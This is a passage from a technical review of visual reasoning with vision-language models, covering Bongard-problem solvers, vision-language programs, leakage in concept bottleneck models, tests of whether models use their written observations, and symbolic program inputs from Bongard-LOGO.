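One approach is to build a vocabulary that covers many puzzles. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2024), in *Solving Bongard Problems With a Visual Language and Pragmatic Constraints*, built a visual language by hand and used Bayesian inference to choose among the rules it can express. In its general form, Bayesian inference gives a rule *r* the probability

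P(*r* | images) ∝ P(images | *r*) · P(*r*),

where P(*r*) is the probability of the rule before anyone looks at the images. If the language cannot express a rule, then P(*r*) is 0, and no image can raise it. The calculation can therefore be perfectly sound and still miss the answer because the language lacks a word.

*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* takes the opposite approach and creates new measurements for each rule. Given the puzzle, a VLM first proposes 12 rules in English. To vary the proposals, the prompts for six include the rules of the three preceding puzzles, and the prompts for the other six include the rules of three random puzzles. The VLM then writes Python programs to test each rule. For "elongated" versus "compact" shapes, a program might measure how close each shape is to a circle.

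The program also needs a cutoff between elongated and compact, which is hard to guess. The VLM therefore leaves the cutoff as a parameter θ and gives only a plausible range. A numerical search then takes 15 steps to look for the value that classifies the most training images correctly:

θ* = arg max (1/*N*) Σ 1[π(*x*ᵢ, θ) = *y*ᵢ].

Here π is the program, *N* is the number of training images, and 1[…] equals 1 if the program's answer for image *x*ᵢ matches the label *y*ᵢ and 0 otherwise. If the best value still leaves errors, the VLM revises the program once. Programs that get at least 90% of the training images right can classify new images. If no program reaches 90%, the VLM classifies the new images itself by reasoning in text.

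The researchers tested the system on 99 of Bongard's original puzzles. In one test it had to find the rule, and in the other it received the correct rule and only had to classify images it had not seen.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved, model alone | 44 | 24 |
| Puzzles solved, full system | 51 | 31 |
| Accuracy with the correct rule, model alone | 83.5% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy with the correct rule, programs only | 82.1% | 72.7% |
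| Accuracy with the correct rule, full system | 86.5% | 79.0% |

People solved 47 puzzles on average, and the best five averaged about 63. OpenAI's o1 solved 43 in an earlier evaluation. The paper calls this a significant improvement on previous automatic solvers, which include the hand-built language of Depeweg and colleagues.

The 51 puzzles were solved using programs and text reasoning together, so the result doesn't show what programs can do alone. With the correct rule, Claude's programs did better than its text reasoning on spatial puzzles (79.2% against 74.4%) but worse on number puzzles (75.6% against 87.8%). The paper suggests that many number puzzles require dividing each image into parts in its own way, which is hard to write as code.

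The results support the view of Chalmers and colleagues that choosing what to look for is hard. Once the system had the correct rule, it classified 86.5% of new images correctly, but it found the rule for only about half of the puzzles. These figures measure different things, and guessing would classify 50% of the images correctly. Problem 75, whose rule is that a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc, is clearer evidence. VLMs did about as well as people, or better, on earlier puzzles about concave shapes and about triangles. But the system failed on Problem 75 because the VLM never proposed the rule combining the two, although it could use any word in English.

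The score of 51 may also be somewhat too high, because Bongard's solutions are on the internet and may have been in the models' training data. The researchers checked for memorization by swapping the positive and negative images, which barely changed Claude's accuracy (83.8% against 83.5%). But they did this only in the test that supplies the rule, so the check can't show whether a model gave a memorized rule when asked to find one.

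### How language models choose the words

*Symbol-LLM* (2023) was an early attempt to let a language model choose the vocabulary, generating both the symbols and the rules for recognizing human activities. Vision-Language Programs fits the words more closely to the problem, because its VLM receives the task's images before it proposes any. This partly answers Chalmers and colleagues, since the description of a photograph depends on the task. The same beach photograph might yield `surfboard` in one task and `umbrella` in another.

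People still shape the vocabulary. The prompt for objects tells the VLM to avoid "minor details like shadows or textures", which is sensible for most photographs but would hurt if the rule concerned long shadows. The VLM then proposes properties and actions for the objects it has already named, so if it misses an object, it is unlikely to propose suitable properties for it. Wüst and colleagues also set the number of words by dataset. They left out actions on CLEVR-Hans3 and asked for five on Bongard-RWR but only three on Bongard-OpenWorld and COCOLogic. Although they no longer picked the words by hand, they used what they knew about each dataset to decide how many words and which kinds it would need.

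To see how often the VLM proposed the right words, the researchers compared its proposals with the true rule for each task. For Bongard-HOI, COCOLogic and CLEVR-Hans3, they took the objects, properties and actions directly from the rule. The rules in Bongard-OpenWorld and Bongard-RWR are vaguer, so GPT-4o extracted the words from them. GPT-4o also checked whether each word, or one with nearly the same meaning, was among the proposals.

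The VLMs missed the right words most often on Bongard-RWR, for objects, properties and actions alike, and the programs did little better than guessing on that dataset. The programs generally did better on datasets with better vocabularies. That fits the objection, but the five datasets also differ in other ways. Abstract rules may be harder both to put into words and to see in a photograph, in which case a better vocabulary would help only a little.

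The measurement also has weaknesses. On the two vaguer datasets, GPT-4o both decided which words were necessary and judged whether they were there, so a mistake in the first step would carry over into the second. Some rules also don't fit the format. "Aerial view" describes where the camera was, not an object in the picture or a property of one. An extractor could write `[[lake, aerial view]]`, but it would be odd to list the camera's position as a property of the lake.

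Even the right nouns can be useless if the program has no way to relate them. Bongard problems 36 and 37 both have the rule "triangle above circle". InternVL3-8B struggled to find it, whether it answered directly or supplied lists for a program. A list can record a property of the triangle, such as being at the top, but "above" is a relation between two objects, and the original set of functions did not include it. Wüst and colleagues showed GPT-5 the existing functions and ten images from problem 36, and asked for five new functions. The additions included `left_of`, `above` and `below`. The search then found

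`(below IMG circle triangle)`

for problem 36 and

`(above IMG triangle circle)`

for problem 37.

This shows that a model can add a missing relation without anyone writing the function by hand, but not that a system can detect when one is missing. The researchers had already seen that spatial relations were missing, and they chose two puzzles that share a rule. The puzzles are also famous, so GPT-5's training data may have included them. A stronger test would use many unfamiliar puzzles, let the system decide when to request new functions, and count how often it requests the right ones.

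### What a word means to the search

The function `above` sends a question to the VLM, and its name describes what the researchers hope the VLM will check. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned against names of this kind, which he called wishful mnemonics. In a blog post, Paine (2009) explains that they describe what a programmer would like the code to do rather than what it does. McDermott's example was a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He wrote that such a person "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). McDermott recommended calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince someone that it does part of what understanding involves.

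The same exercise works on a list. Suppose someone replaces `candles` with `G0034` in the vocabulary and in every stored list. The search would find the same rule, with `G0034` in place of `candles`, because it only counts how often words occur and checks whether they match. The search treats `candles` as an arbitrary label, so everything a reader understands about candles from the program comes from the reader's own knowledge of the word.

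The comparison with McDermott's programmer is inexact because a loop's name doesn't affect what the loop does, whereas in Vision-Language Programs the VLM uses the word `candles` to decide what to report. But the VLM may not use a word as the reader would. In problem 36, the triangle is higher in the picture than the circle, while problem 46 has the rule "triangle on top of circle" and takes depth perception to solve. A VLM might answer yes to `above` in both cases, and the program would look the same. McDermott's advice suggests checking this by hiding the function's name, showing someone the images for which it returned true and those for which it returned false, and asking what the function detects.

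### Words that were never available

If `small` is missing from a list, the VLM may have detected nothing small, it may have failed to use the word, as it did on CLEVR-Hans3, or the word may not have been in the vocabulary. Readers can check the last explanation if they have the vocabulary, which is a good reason to publish it with the list. But the vocabulary contains only the words that someone or something proposed, so readers can notice that an important word is absent only if they think of it themselves. Readers who could do that reliably would already know a good deal about the answer.

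In the surfboard task, for example, the true rule was "carry surfboard", but the programs that Wüst and colleagues print for it test for `holding`, `walking` or `standing`, even with 100 support images. None of them contains the word "carry". The programs don't show whether the VLM never proposed that word or proposed it but other words fitted the images better.

A missing word may not cause a visible failure, because the search can often find a substitute. If each of the 30,450 programs that join two simple tests on Bongard-HOI sorted the 12 support images at random, about seven would get every image right by luck. With 20 images, the expected number falls to 0.03. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real programs don't sort at random and many overlap. But they suggest that a perfect score on 12 images is poor evidence that the vocabulary contained the right words.

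To measure how much the choice of vocabulary matters, researchers could run the system on tasks with known rules, first with the VLM's own vocabulary and then with words from the true rule replacing its least useful proposals. The vocabulary would stay the same size, so the search would be no harder, and the extractor, functions and time limit would not change. If accuracy on Bongard-RWR rose sharply, missing words would be a major cause of the poor results there. If it hardly changed, the cause would more likely be the lists or the functions. A further run in which people fill in the lists could distinguish between those two.

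The reverse experiment would show how often readers get no warning that the vocabulary is missing a word. Researchers would start with a vocabulary that contains the right words, delete one that the rule needs, and run the search again. Sometimes the best program would misclassify several support images, giving readers reason to suspect a gap. In other cases the search would find a substitute that fits every support image but fails on new ones. The more often that happens, the less readers can learn from reading a program about whether its vocabulary contained the right words.

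## The case for letting the model see past the list, and what that costs

If the vocabulary lacks a word that the task needs, a strict bottleneck discards the visual information that word would have captured, and no decision rule can recover it. Some researchers conclude that the decision should be able to draw on more than the named concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for this in detail. The paper is about concept bottleneck models, but a list with missing words has the same problem.

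Suppose a classifier has to recognize reptiles but has no concept for scales. However well it detects its other concepts, it will confuse some reptiles with other animals. A strict bottleneck costs nothing only if

I(*Y*; *X* ∣ *C*) ≈ 0,

where *X* is the image, *C* the true values of the concepts and *Y* the correct answer. The left side is how much the image would still reduce the uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knew every concept value. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real tasks seldom meet this condition, because labeling images with concepts is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. Language models can propose concepts cheaply, but systems that use them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, so their concept sets probably leave something out too.

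An experiment on bird photographs suggests how much accuracy a model can lose when it must answer from the list alone. The dataset, CUB, covers 200 species and normally comes with 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as black wings. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of them and trained two models. The strict model used only the 22 concept scores and named the right species for 47.6% of the photographs. The hybrid also used 500 unnamed numbers, which could carry any information about the image, and reached 73.3%. The two models recognized the concepts about equally well.

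### Leakage that leaves the concepts usable

A common objection to such extra information is that people lose control of the model. If someone corrects a concept, the answer may not change, or may change in an unexpected way. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this depends on where the extra information sits. Split the representation of each concept *i* into a part C̄ᵢ, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a remainder *R*ᵢ. Leakage is *benign* if it meets two conditions:

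- *Sufficiency*: I(*Y*; *R* ∣ *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* ∣ *C*). Together, the remainders hold everything that the image reveals about the answer beyond the true concepts.
- *Localization*: I(*Y*; C̄ᵢ ∣ *R*ᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *C*ᵢ ∣ *C*₋ᵢ). What concept *i* contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction changes. (Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of all the other concepts and *C*₋ᵢ for their true values.)

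To encourage this kind of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

*L*int = E[*L*y(*f*(*g*(*x* ∣ *C* := *c*)), *y*)].

Here *g*(*x* ∣ *C* := *c*) is the extractor's output after the true values *c* have replaced all its concept predictions, and *L*y measures the error of the final answer. The lowest loss that any decision rule can reach is the uncertainty that remains once it has both *C* and *R*:

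H(*Y* ∣ *C*, *R*) = H(*Y* ∣ *C*) − I(*Y*; *R* ∣ *C*).

Training cannot change H(*Y* ∣ *C*), so it can lower this loss only by raising I(*Y*; *R* ∣ *C*), which is what sufficiency requires. Localization has no such guarantee. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend toward simple solutions, and that reading a concept from where corrections go is simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

The results fit the hypothesis. Large hybrid models with 22 concepts gained almost nothing from corrections without the extra term, but with it their accuracy rose as they received more true concept values. The same trend appeared on four other datasets.

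For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights in the strict model and in the hybrid. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five, while two strict models with different random starting points shared 4.45. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the hybrid shouldn't be called interpretable if the strict model is.

The five largest weights leave out most of the model. Hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the gap of almost 26 points in accuracy suggests that the unnamed numbers determined many of the answers. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user cannot fully reconstruct the reasoning of a leaky model, but holds that no model with incomplete concepts can fully explain its predictions. That seems wrong for a strict model. Its concepts may be too few to explain why a bird belongs to a particular species, but they do explain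 why the model gave its answer, because the answer follows from the concept values even when it is mistaken. The hybrid is the better choice for someone who wants an accurate bird classifier that accepts corrections, but anyone who has to find out why a system made a certain decision has a good reason to prefer the strict model.

### How a score carries more than its name

Leakage can occur through a single concept score, without 500 extra numbers. Suppose half of a set of photographs show birthday parties, half show dinners, and all contain lit candles. The task is to tell parties from dinners, and the only concept is `candles`. Its true value is always "yes", so that value can't distinguish them. But suppose the network gives `candles` a score of 0.97 at every party and 0.83 at every dinner. Both scores correctly indicate "yes", but a rule that answers "party" whenever the score is above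 0.9 will classify every photograph correctly.

Training can easily produce this pattern if it rewards good concept scores and good answers together. With the usual logarithmic penalty, lowering the score from 0.97 to 0.83 on half the photographs raises the average concept loss only from 0.03 to 0.11, but the loss on the answer can fall from 0.69, the value for guessing, to nearly 0.

Researchers measure this in several ways. Espinosa Zarlenga compares how much the score Ĉ and the true concept value *C* each reveal about the answer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) measures how much information a score *Z* still carries about the image once the true concept value is known. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) takes the model's accuracy and subtracts the best accuracy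 possible using only the true concept values.

| Measure | Formula | In the candle example |
|---|---|---|
| Extra information about the answer | I(Ĉ; *Y*) − I(*C*; *Y*) | 1 − 0 = 1 bit |
| Extra information about the image | I(*Z*; *X* ∣ *C*) | 1 bit |
| Extra accuracy | max(ACCmodel − ACCbest, 0) | 100% − 50% = 50 points |

Extra accuracy is the easiest measure of leakage to understand, but the best possible accuracy without leakage is hard to know outside artificial datasets. A result of zero also doesn't rule out leakage, since a model may lose as much accuracy by misjudging concepts as it gains from leaked information.

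Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each score to be good enough to recover its concept but doesn't require it to exclude anything else. A score could even encode the entire image and still predict its concept perfectly. To fix this, they add a small second network that predicts the score from the true concept value alone, and they penalize any difference between the prediction and the score. In the candle example, this would push 0.97 and 0.83 toward a single value.

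They also point out that a correction can cause a mistake even when it is true. To tell a model that a concept is present, someone has to choose a score for it, commonly the 95th percentile of the scores seen so far, which is 0.97 for `candles`. If a person confirms that a photograph of a dinner contains candles, the score for `candles` rises from 0.83 to 0.97, and the model's answer changes from "dinner", which was correct, to "party".

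When a pretrained VLM supplies the concept scores, the words may hardly matter at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced sensible concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs", and separately with terms from Roman law. Models that were linear throughout still classified over 85% of images correctly on a dataset with 100 classes. The reason is simple algebra. If *h* is the network's numerical representation of the image, the concept layer multiplies it by a matrix *W*c and the classifier multiplies the result by a matrix *W*f, so that

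*W*f(*W*c*h*) = (*W*f*W*c)*h* = *Wh*.

With enough concepts, training can set *W*f so that *W* is almost any linear classifier, whatever words name the concepts. Wang and Paschke (2026) likewise warn in *Concept Flow Models* that leakage increases as the number of concepts approaches the number of dimensions in *h*. When the two numbers are equal, the scores can determine *h* completely.

Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step before the concept scores, and replacing the concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. That is a real improvement, but their models score above 80% with relevant concepts, so with random strings they still got more than half the answers right, compared with 1% for guessing.

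### What yes-or-no concepts fix and what they cost

A *hard* concept is either present or absent, while a *soft* one has a score. Rounding both candle scores to "yes" removes the difference between them, so the decision rule again does no better than guessing. Object and action lists are hard because a word is either in the list or not.

The candle example also shows the drawback of hard concepts. The soft model was right every time, while the hard one was right half the time. Hard concepts can't make up for an incomplete vocabulary. They also discard real uncertainty about what is in the image, since a clear view of a candle and a doubtful one produce the same entry.

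Hard concepts can still leak information through the extractor's mistakes. If an extractor usually overlooks candles at dinners but not at parties, the word `candles` becomes a sign of a party, even though both kinds of photograph contain them. This leakage is easier to detect than leakage through soft scores, because anyone who compares the list with the image can see that `candles` is missing, whereas nobody can tell from a photograph whether a score of 0.83 should have been 0.97.

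### Models that keep the image in view

The image-in-view design gives the model the most information beyond the list, but the written observations may then have no effect on its decision. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) found that a VLM trained to reason at length could answer 32.1% of a sample of 1,000 questions correctly without writing any observations or reasoning. The text was unnecessary for those questions, but this doesn't show whether the model used the text when it was there. Testing that requires altering the text and checking whether the answer changes.

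Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested two models, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small details in high-resolution images. Both models reason in text and can call a tool to zoom in on part of the image, which adds the enlarged crop to their input alongside the original. In one test, the researchers replaced the crop with a region from the wrong place. In the other, they had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the written reasoning. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

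| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Wrong crop | Wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | 89.00% | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | 76.25% | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | 70.75% | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | 87.43% | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | 76.06% | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | 73.72% | −0.55 | −3.16 |

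All the drops from wrong text were statistically significant, and none of the changes from wrong crops were. Replacing the crops with random noise also made little difference.

These results suggest that the crop usually wasn't the evidence for the answer, although a reader of the transcript would naturally assume it was. But ignoring a wrong crop is not a fault in itself when the model can still see the whole image. Many of the original crops were also poor, and replacing one useless crop with another is unlikely to change the answer. On V* Bench, human annotators judged that only 56% of DeepEyes's crops and 44% of Pixel-Reasoner's contained enough to answer the question.

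A written list is text, so the effect of wrong text is the more relevant result. It shows that what a model writes can influence its answer. However, the instructions to GPT-4o required the mistake to match one of the wrong answer options. If the question was about the color of a cart, the altered text would name a wrong color from the choices. The models may have copied that answer rather than reasoned from a false observation. The influence was also limited, since DeepEyes still got about 76% of the V* Bench questions right after the text had pointed to a wrong option.

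Training can make a model depend more on its crops. Liu and colleagues rewarded a model when a separate VLM could answer the question from the crop alone, with a larger reward for smaller crops. After this training, wrong crops lowered the model's V* Bench score by 3.66 points, a statistically significant drop but still far smaller than the 17.80-point drop from wrong text.

### Editing the observations themselves

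*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) comes closer to testing a list. The study breaks written reasoning about videos into entities, relations and attributes, much like the contents of a scene graph, and replaces some of them with plausible false ones. The models tended to continue from the false text even though the video contradicted it. The study calls this tendency "text inertia".

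They do not always do so. In a similar test, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) starts a model's reasoning with a false description of the image. One model at first accepted a statement that a boat was far from some potted plants, then pointed out an inconsistency and correctly answered that they were next to each other. Other corrections relied on general knowledge, such as the fact that kites usually fly higher than volleyballs. So an answer that contradicts the text doesn't necessarily come from the image.

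A model can also write a correct observation and not use it. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) describes a geometry problem in which the model Vision-SR1 correctly wrote that an angle was 55°, then used 125° in its calculation without comment. *MIRA* (2026) reports that models revise what they have written about an image but keep the reasoning that followed from the old version. A person who checked only the observations in these cases would find nothing wrong.

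Scene graphs raise the same problem. *Do Embodied VLMs Actually Use Their Scene-Graph Memory?* (2026) warns that a fine-tuned model can score well "while its graph goes unread". Its test swaps in a scene graph from a different episode and checks whether this changes more answers than rerunning the original test does. A model that received the graph's nodes as separate inputs did measurably depend on them.

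The type of model matters too. In *VBVR-Pro* (2026), systems that reason by generating images or video still partly worked after researchers contradicted their intermediate text, for instance by changing "left" to "right". These studies suggest that written observations often affect the answer, but a reader can't assume that a particular list did.

### Whether a program closes every side route

Vision-Language Programs avoid most of these problems. The program receives words without scores, so it can't use the difference between 0.97 and 0.83. The VLM fills in each list without access to the image's label, and the list doesn't change during the search. Nobody trains the VLM to make its entries more useful for the answer, which removes the training pressure that separated the two candle scores.

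The VLM sees the task's images together when it proposes the vocabulary, so it may guess the rule and include its guess as a word. If it proposes `birthday party`, the search could return a program that tests only for that entry. The bottleneck would be intact and the list faithful, but the entry would already be the answer, and a reader wouldn't learn whether the VLM based it on the cake, the balloons or the guests' faces.

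The VLM also processes the whole photograph when it generates each word, so it may add `lit` partly because there is a cake on the table. The search can then use this tendency, because it selects whatever entries fit the labels, even false entries, which is one way a reasoning shortcut can arise. Finally, the functions that Wüst and colleagues added for size and spatial relations bypass the list altogether.

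### Testing whether a list produced an answer

A VLM might write a list for a photograph and, with the photograph still in view, answer whether someone is carrying a surfboard. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies a method to language models that would suit this case. Researchers edit the structured record that the model has produced, return it as though the model had written it that way, and have the model generate only its final verdict, so it can't write a new record first.

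Editing the list is not enough on its own. If someone deletes `[holding, person, surfboard]` and the answer is still "yes", the model may have ignored the list from the start. Or it may have used the list when it was complete and turned to the image when the entry was gone. To separate these cases, researchers also need to change the image, for example by editing the photograph so that the board stands in the sand. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses this kind of edit, removing from an image what the model's explanation cites. Combining both edits gives four conditions:

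| What the answer depends on | Board carried, entry present | Board carried, entry deleted | Board in sand, entry present | Board in sand, entry deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the list | yes | no | yes | no |
| Only the image | yes | yes | no | no |
| Either is enough | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Both are necessary | yes | no | no | no |

The experiment needs controls. Image editors can leave traces that affect a model, so *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) also runs images through the editor without requesting a change. The equivalent control for a list is to delete an irrelevant entry, such as the color of a towel. If the model samples its answers, researchers should repeat each condition perhaps 20 times to measure how much the answer varies when nothing has changed.

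*Breaking the Chain* varies how strongly its prompt tells the model to trust the edited record, and the strongest version calls the record "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". An instruction like that could create the dependence that the experiment is meant to detect, so the experiment should use the system's normal prompt. If the system normally reasons between the list and the answer, a second run should allow that reasoning, since the model may correct a false entry there.

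A model might also follow an edited entry because it tends to follow any text it is given. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) found that models sometimes copy a false description supplied by someone else, even when the image contradicts it. Researchers could check for this by moving the false entry from the list to the user's question. If the answer changes just as often, the model is probably following text in general rather than its own list in particular.

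A program that reads only the list needs none of these precautions, because its code already shows which entries matter.

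## How well models reason from lists without errors

When a system that bases its answers on a list gets one wrong, the error may be in the list or in the reasoning. Researchers can test the reasoning alone by giving a model a list they know is correct. Computer-generated drawings, unlike photographs, come with such a list, because the program that drew a figure is also a complete description of it.

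### Bongard problems as drawing programs

*Bongard-LOGO* (2020) is a benchmark of Bongard problems with abstract figures. A short program draws each figure stroke by stroke, as in the programming language LOGO. In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) gave language models these programs instead of the images. For each problem, a model received six positive programs, six negative ones and a query program. It had to state a rule and label the query.

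One figure, an example of the concept "closed shape", has a program with three entries. The second is `line_square_1.000-0.833`, which gives the type of stroke, its style, its length and, after the hyphen, a turn. (`square` is a style of line here, not a shape.) Split into these parts, the whole program is:

| Entry | Stroke | Style | Length | Turn value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | line | normal | 1.000 | 0.500 |
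| Second | line | square | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| Third | line | normal | 1.000 | 0.833 |

A turn value *v* means a left turn of 360 · (*v* − 0.5) degrees, so 0.500 is no turn and 0.833 is about 120 degrees to the left. The three equal lines therefore form a triangle. An object list would name the shape, but this program does not contain the words "triangle" or "closed", so the model has to work out the shape from the strokes.

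Vaishnav and Tammet tested 12 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 2,000 problems. In Free-form problems, a sequence of strokes defines the rule. Basic problems combine shapes from a library. Human-designed problems use shapes people created and often depend on the structure of the whole figure. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Input | Free-form | Basic | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
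| Programs, average of 12 models | 78.1% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Programs and the correct rule, average of 12 models | 79.3% | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| English drawing instructions, average of 12 models | 79.3% | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| Images, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.2% | 49.8% | 50.1% |

Phi-4-Reasoning had the best result with programs, 96.2% on Free-form problems. Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that models fail on the images mainly because they represent them badly, not because of poor reasoning.

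The second row of the table shows that supplying the rule raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points, although a model that has the rule only needs to check whether the query fits it. Many of the errors therefore probably came from working out what the strokes would look like, which is close to perception even though the input is text. Some rules, such as "uneven band four arcs", were also too obscure to help much. With an accurate object list, the models would not have had to work out how the strokes look, so 61% may underestimate how well they can reason from one.

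The English instructions contain an error. The program above draws a closed triangle only if each turn comes before its line, but the English version puts each turn after its line. Anyone who followed it would draw a straight line two units long, then a third stroke that ends well away from the starting point. The longer example in the paper's appendix has the same error. The models still scored slightly higher with the English instructions than with the programs in two of the three categories. This suggests that they often compared the texts with one another instead of picturing the figures, since a comparison still works if all the texts contain the same mistake.

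### Whether the comparison isolates perception

Gemini-2.5-Flash is not one of the 12 models, so its score on the images doesn't show how those models would have done with images. A score of 50% also isn't typical of VLMs on this benchmark. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 62% for GPT-4o.

A fairer test gives the same models both kinds of input. Vaishnav and Tammet come closest to this with four models that accept images: Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-Llama3 and two sizes of Gemma 3. Their appendix also has scores with programs alone for all but LLaVA-Llama3, so the other three models can be averaged separately.

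| Input | Free-form | Basic | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Visual baseline", four models | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| Programs and the query image, four models | 62.4% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Programs and the query image, without LLaVA-Llama3 | 66.8% | 57.0% | 61.1% |
| Programs alone, without LLaVA-Llama3 | 75.2% | 65.9% | 63.8% |

The programs may have helped some of these models, even though the first two rows are about level. LLaVA-Llama3 did no better than guessing even with the programs, but the query image seems to have hurt the other three models, which scored 8.4, 8.9 and 2.8 points higher without it. The paper says adding the image left accuracy "essentially unchanged", which its appendix contradicts. The prompts also differed, so the image may not have caused the whole difference.

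If LLaVA-Llama3 also scored 50% in the visual baseline, the other three models averaged about 67%, 59% and 60% in it. Scores with programs alone would then be roughly 8, 6 and 4 points higher than with images, compared with gaps of 28, 19 and 11 points between the 12 models and Gemini.

Even this smaller advantage is uncertain, because the paper is unclear about what the visual baseline was. The appendix calls it "visual-only", but also says that these models received the query as an image and all the examples as programs. If that applies to the baseline, the paper does not directly compare images with programs for any model.

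In the experiment, language models often classified a figure correctly from an accurate description, so they can do at least some of these puzzles. How much of their trouble with images comes from perception is still unclear.

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence on that point because they tested the same model, GPT-4o, with and without descriptions. GPT-4o first described each Bongard-LOGO image separately, so the descriptions could not contain hints from comparing images. Adding these descriptions to the images raised its accuracy on the puzzles from 62% to 73%. Wang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to better perception, but some of it could come from having more text to reason with.

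They also read the model's reasoning on 100 of these problems and assigned each error to the earliest step that failed. Reasoning mistakes accounted for 6 of 38 errors without the descriptions and 14 of 27 with them. Better descriptions may have exposed reasoning mistakes that earlier perception errors had hidden.

### What happens when the programs are shuffled

A model might solve these problems just from which strokes occur, without using their order or the labels on the examples. To test this, Vaishnav and Tammet shuffled the strokes in the query program and, separately, reassigned the 12 examples at random to the positive and negative sets.

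| Programs | Free-form | Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.1% | 68.8% |
| Query strokes shuffled | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| Examples reassigned | 70.6% | 60.1% |

Shuffling the strokes lowered scores by 20 points on Free-form problems, so the models did respond to order. But shuffling also changes the figure, and the queries kept their original labels. A positive query may no longer fit the rule after shuffling, in which case a correct answer would be marked wrong. The drop also doesn't show whether the models reconstructed the figure or matched sequences of text.

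Randomly reassigning the examples lowered accuracy on Free-form problems by only 7.5 points, which is surprisingly little. Random labels give no information on average about which set the query belongs to, so a model that relied on them should fall to about 50%. In the appendix, the average Free-form accuracy of the nine models tested this way fell from 78.7% to 69.3%, so they kept about two-thirds of their lead over guessing.

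The results on the reshuffled sets may arise because the six original positive programs resemble one another. A positive query then matches half of the examples, whatever their labels, while a negative query probably matches few or none. A model that answers "positive" whenever the query resembles some of the examples would often be right. The models did lean towards "positive". With unshuffled Free-form programs, they classified 98.5% of positive queries correctly but only 61.4% of negative ones. Vaishnav and Tammet suggest instead that the reshuffled sets can still contain other patterns that fit the query. This is less likely, because such patterns should point to the wrong answer as often as to the right one.

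Researchers could check this by removing the labels and asking whether the query belongs with the largest group of similar programs. If accuracy stayed near 70%, much of the apparent skill at finding rules would be the ability to spot similarities.

### When models read lists that a VLM extracted

Wüst and colleagues ran a similar test with lists that contain errors. In their text-only experiment, each VLM reasoned only from its own lists. The table compares these results with the same models' results from images and from program search, averaged over the five datasets.

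| Model | Images | Lists, read by the model | Lists, searched for a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 57.4% | 56.6% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.5% | 61.5% | 68.3% |
| Kimi-VL | 58.5% | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.1% | 56.9% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.4% | 56.0% | 68.9% |

No model did better on average with lists than with images. Qwen3-VL had the largest drop, from 63.4% to 56.0%, but this result is also the least reliable because the model was run only once with lists and gave no final answer in over 60% of cases. The other four models lost less than 2 points on average.

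The clearest evidence that the models reasoned badly comes from CLEVR-Hans3, where they scored between 46% and 56% when reading the lists, while the programs scored between 66% and 86%. The programs did much better than guessing, so the lists must have contained enough information to do so. On Bongard-RWR, neither approach scored above 58.3%, so the lists may have been inadequate.

Wüst and colleagues conclude that most of their method's gains come from the search rather than the list format. The results support this, but they don't show whether the search helps by testing many rules or by applying the chosen one exactly. The search can also adapt to patterns in an extractor's output. If a VLM writes `holding` for every picture of someone carrying a surfboard, the search will use `holding`, while a language model may miss that rule by looking for a more natural one.

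Researchers could give a model the rule that the search found and see whether it applies the rule correctly to new lists. They could also let the model propose rules while a program counts each rule's errors. If that closed most of the gap, the models' main weakness would be in checking rules, not in thinking of them.

### How to separate list quality from reasoning method

Vaishnav and Tammet seem to show that symbols help models reason, and Wüst and colleagues seem to show that they don't, but both findings can be right because the symbols were so different. A drawing program contains everything about a figure, while an extracted list can contain errors and leaves out most of the photograph. A model may reason more easily from the list but have less information about the photograph.

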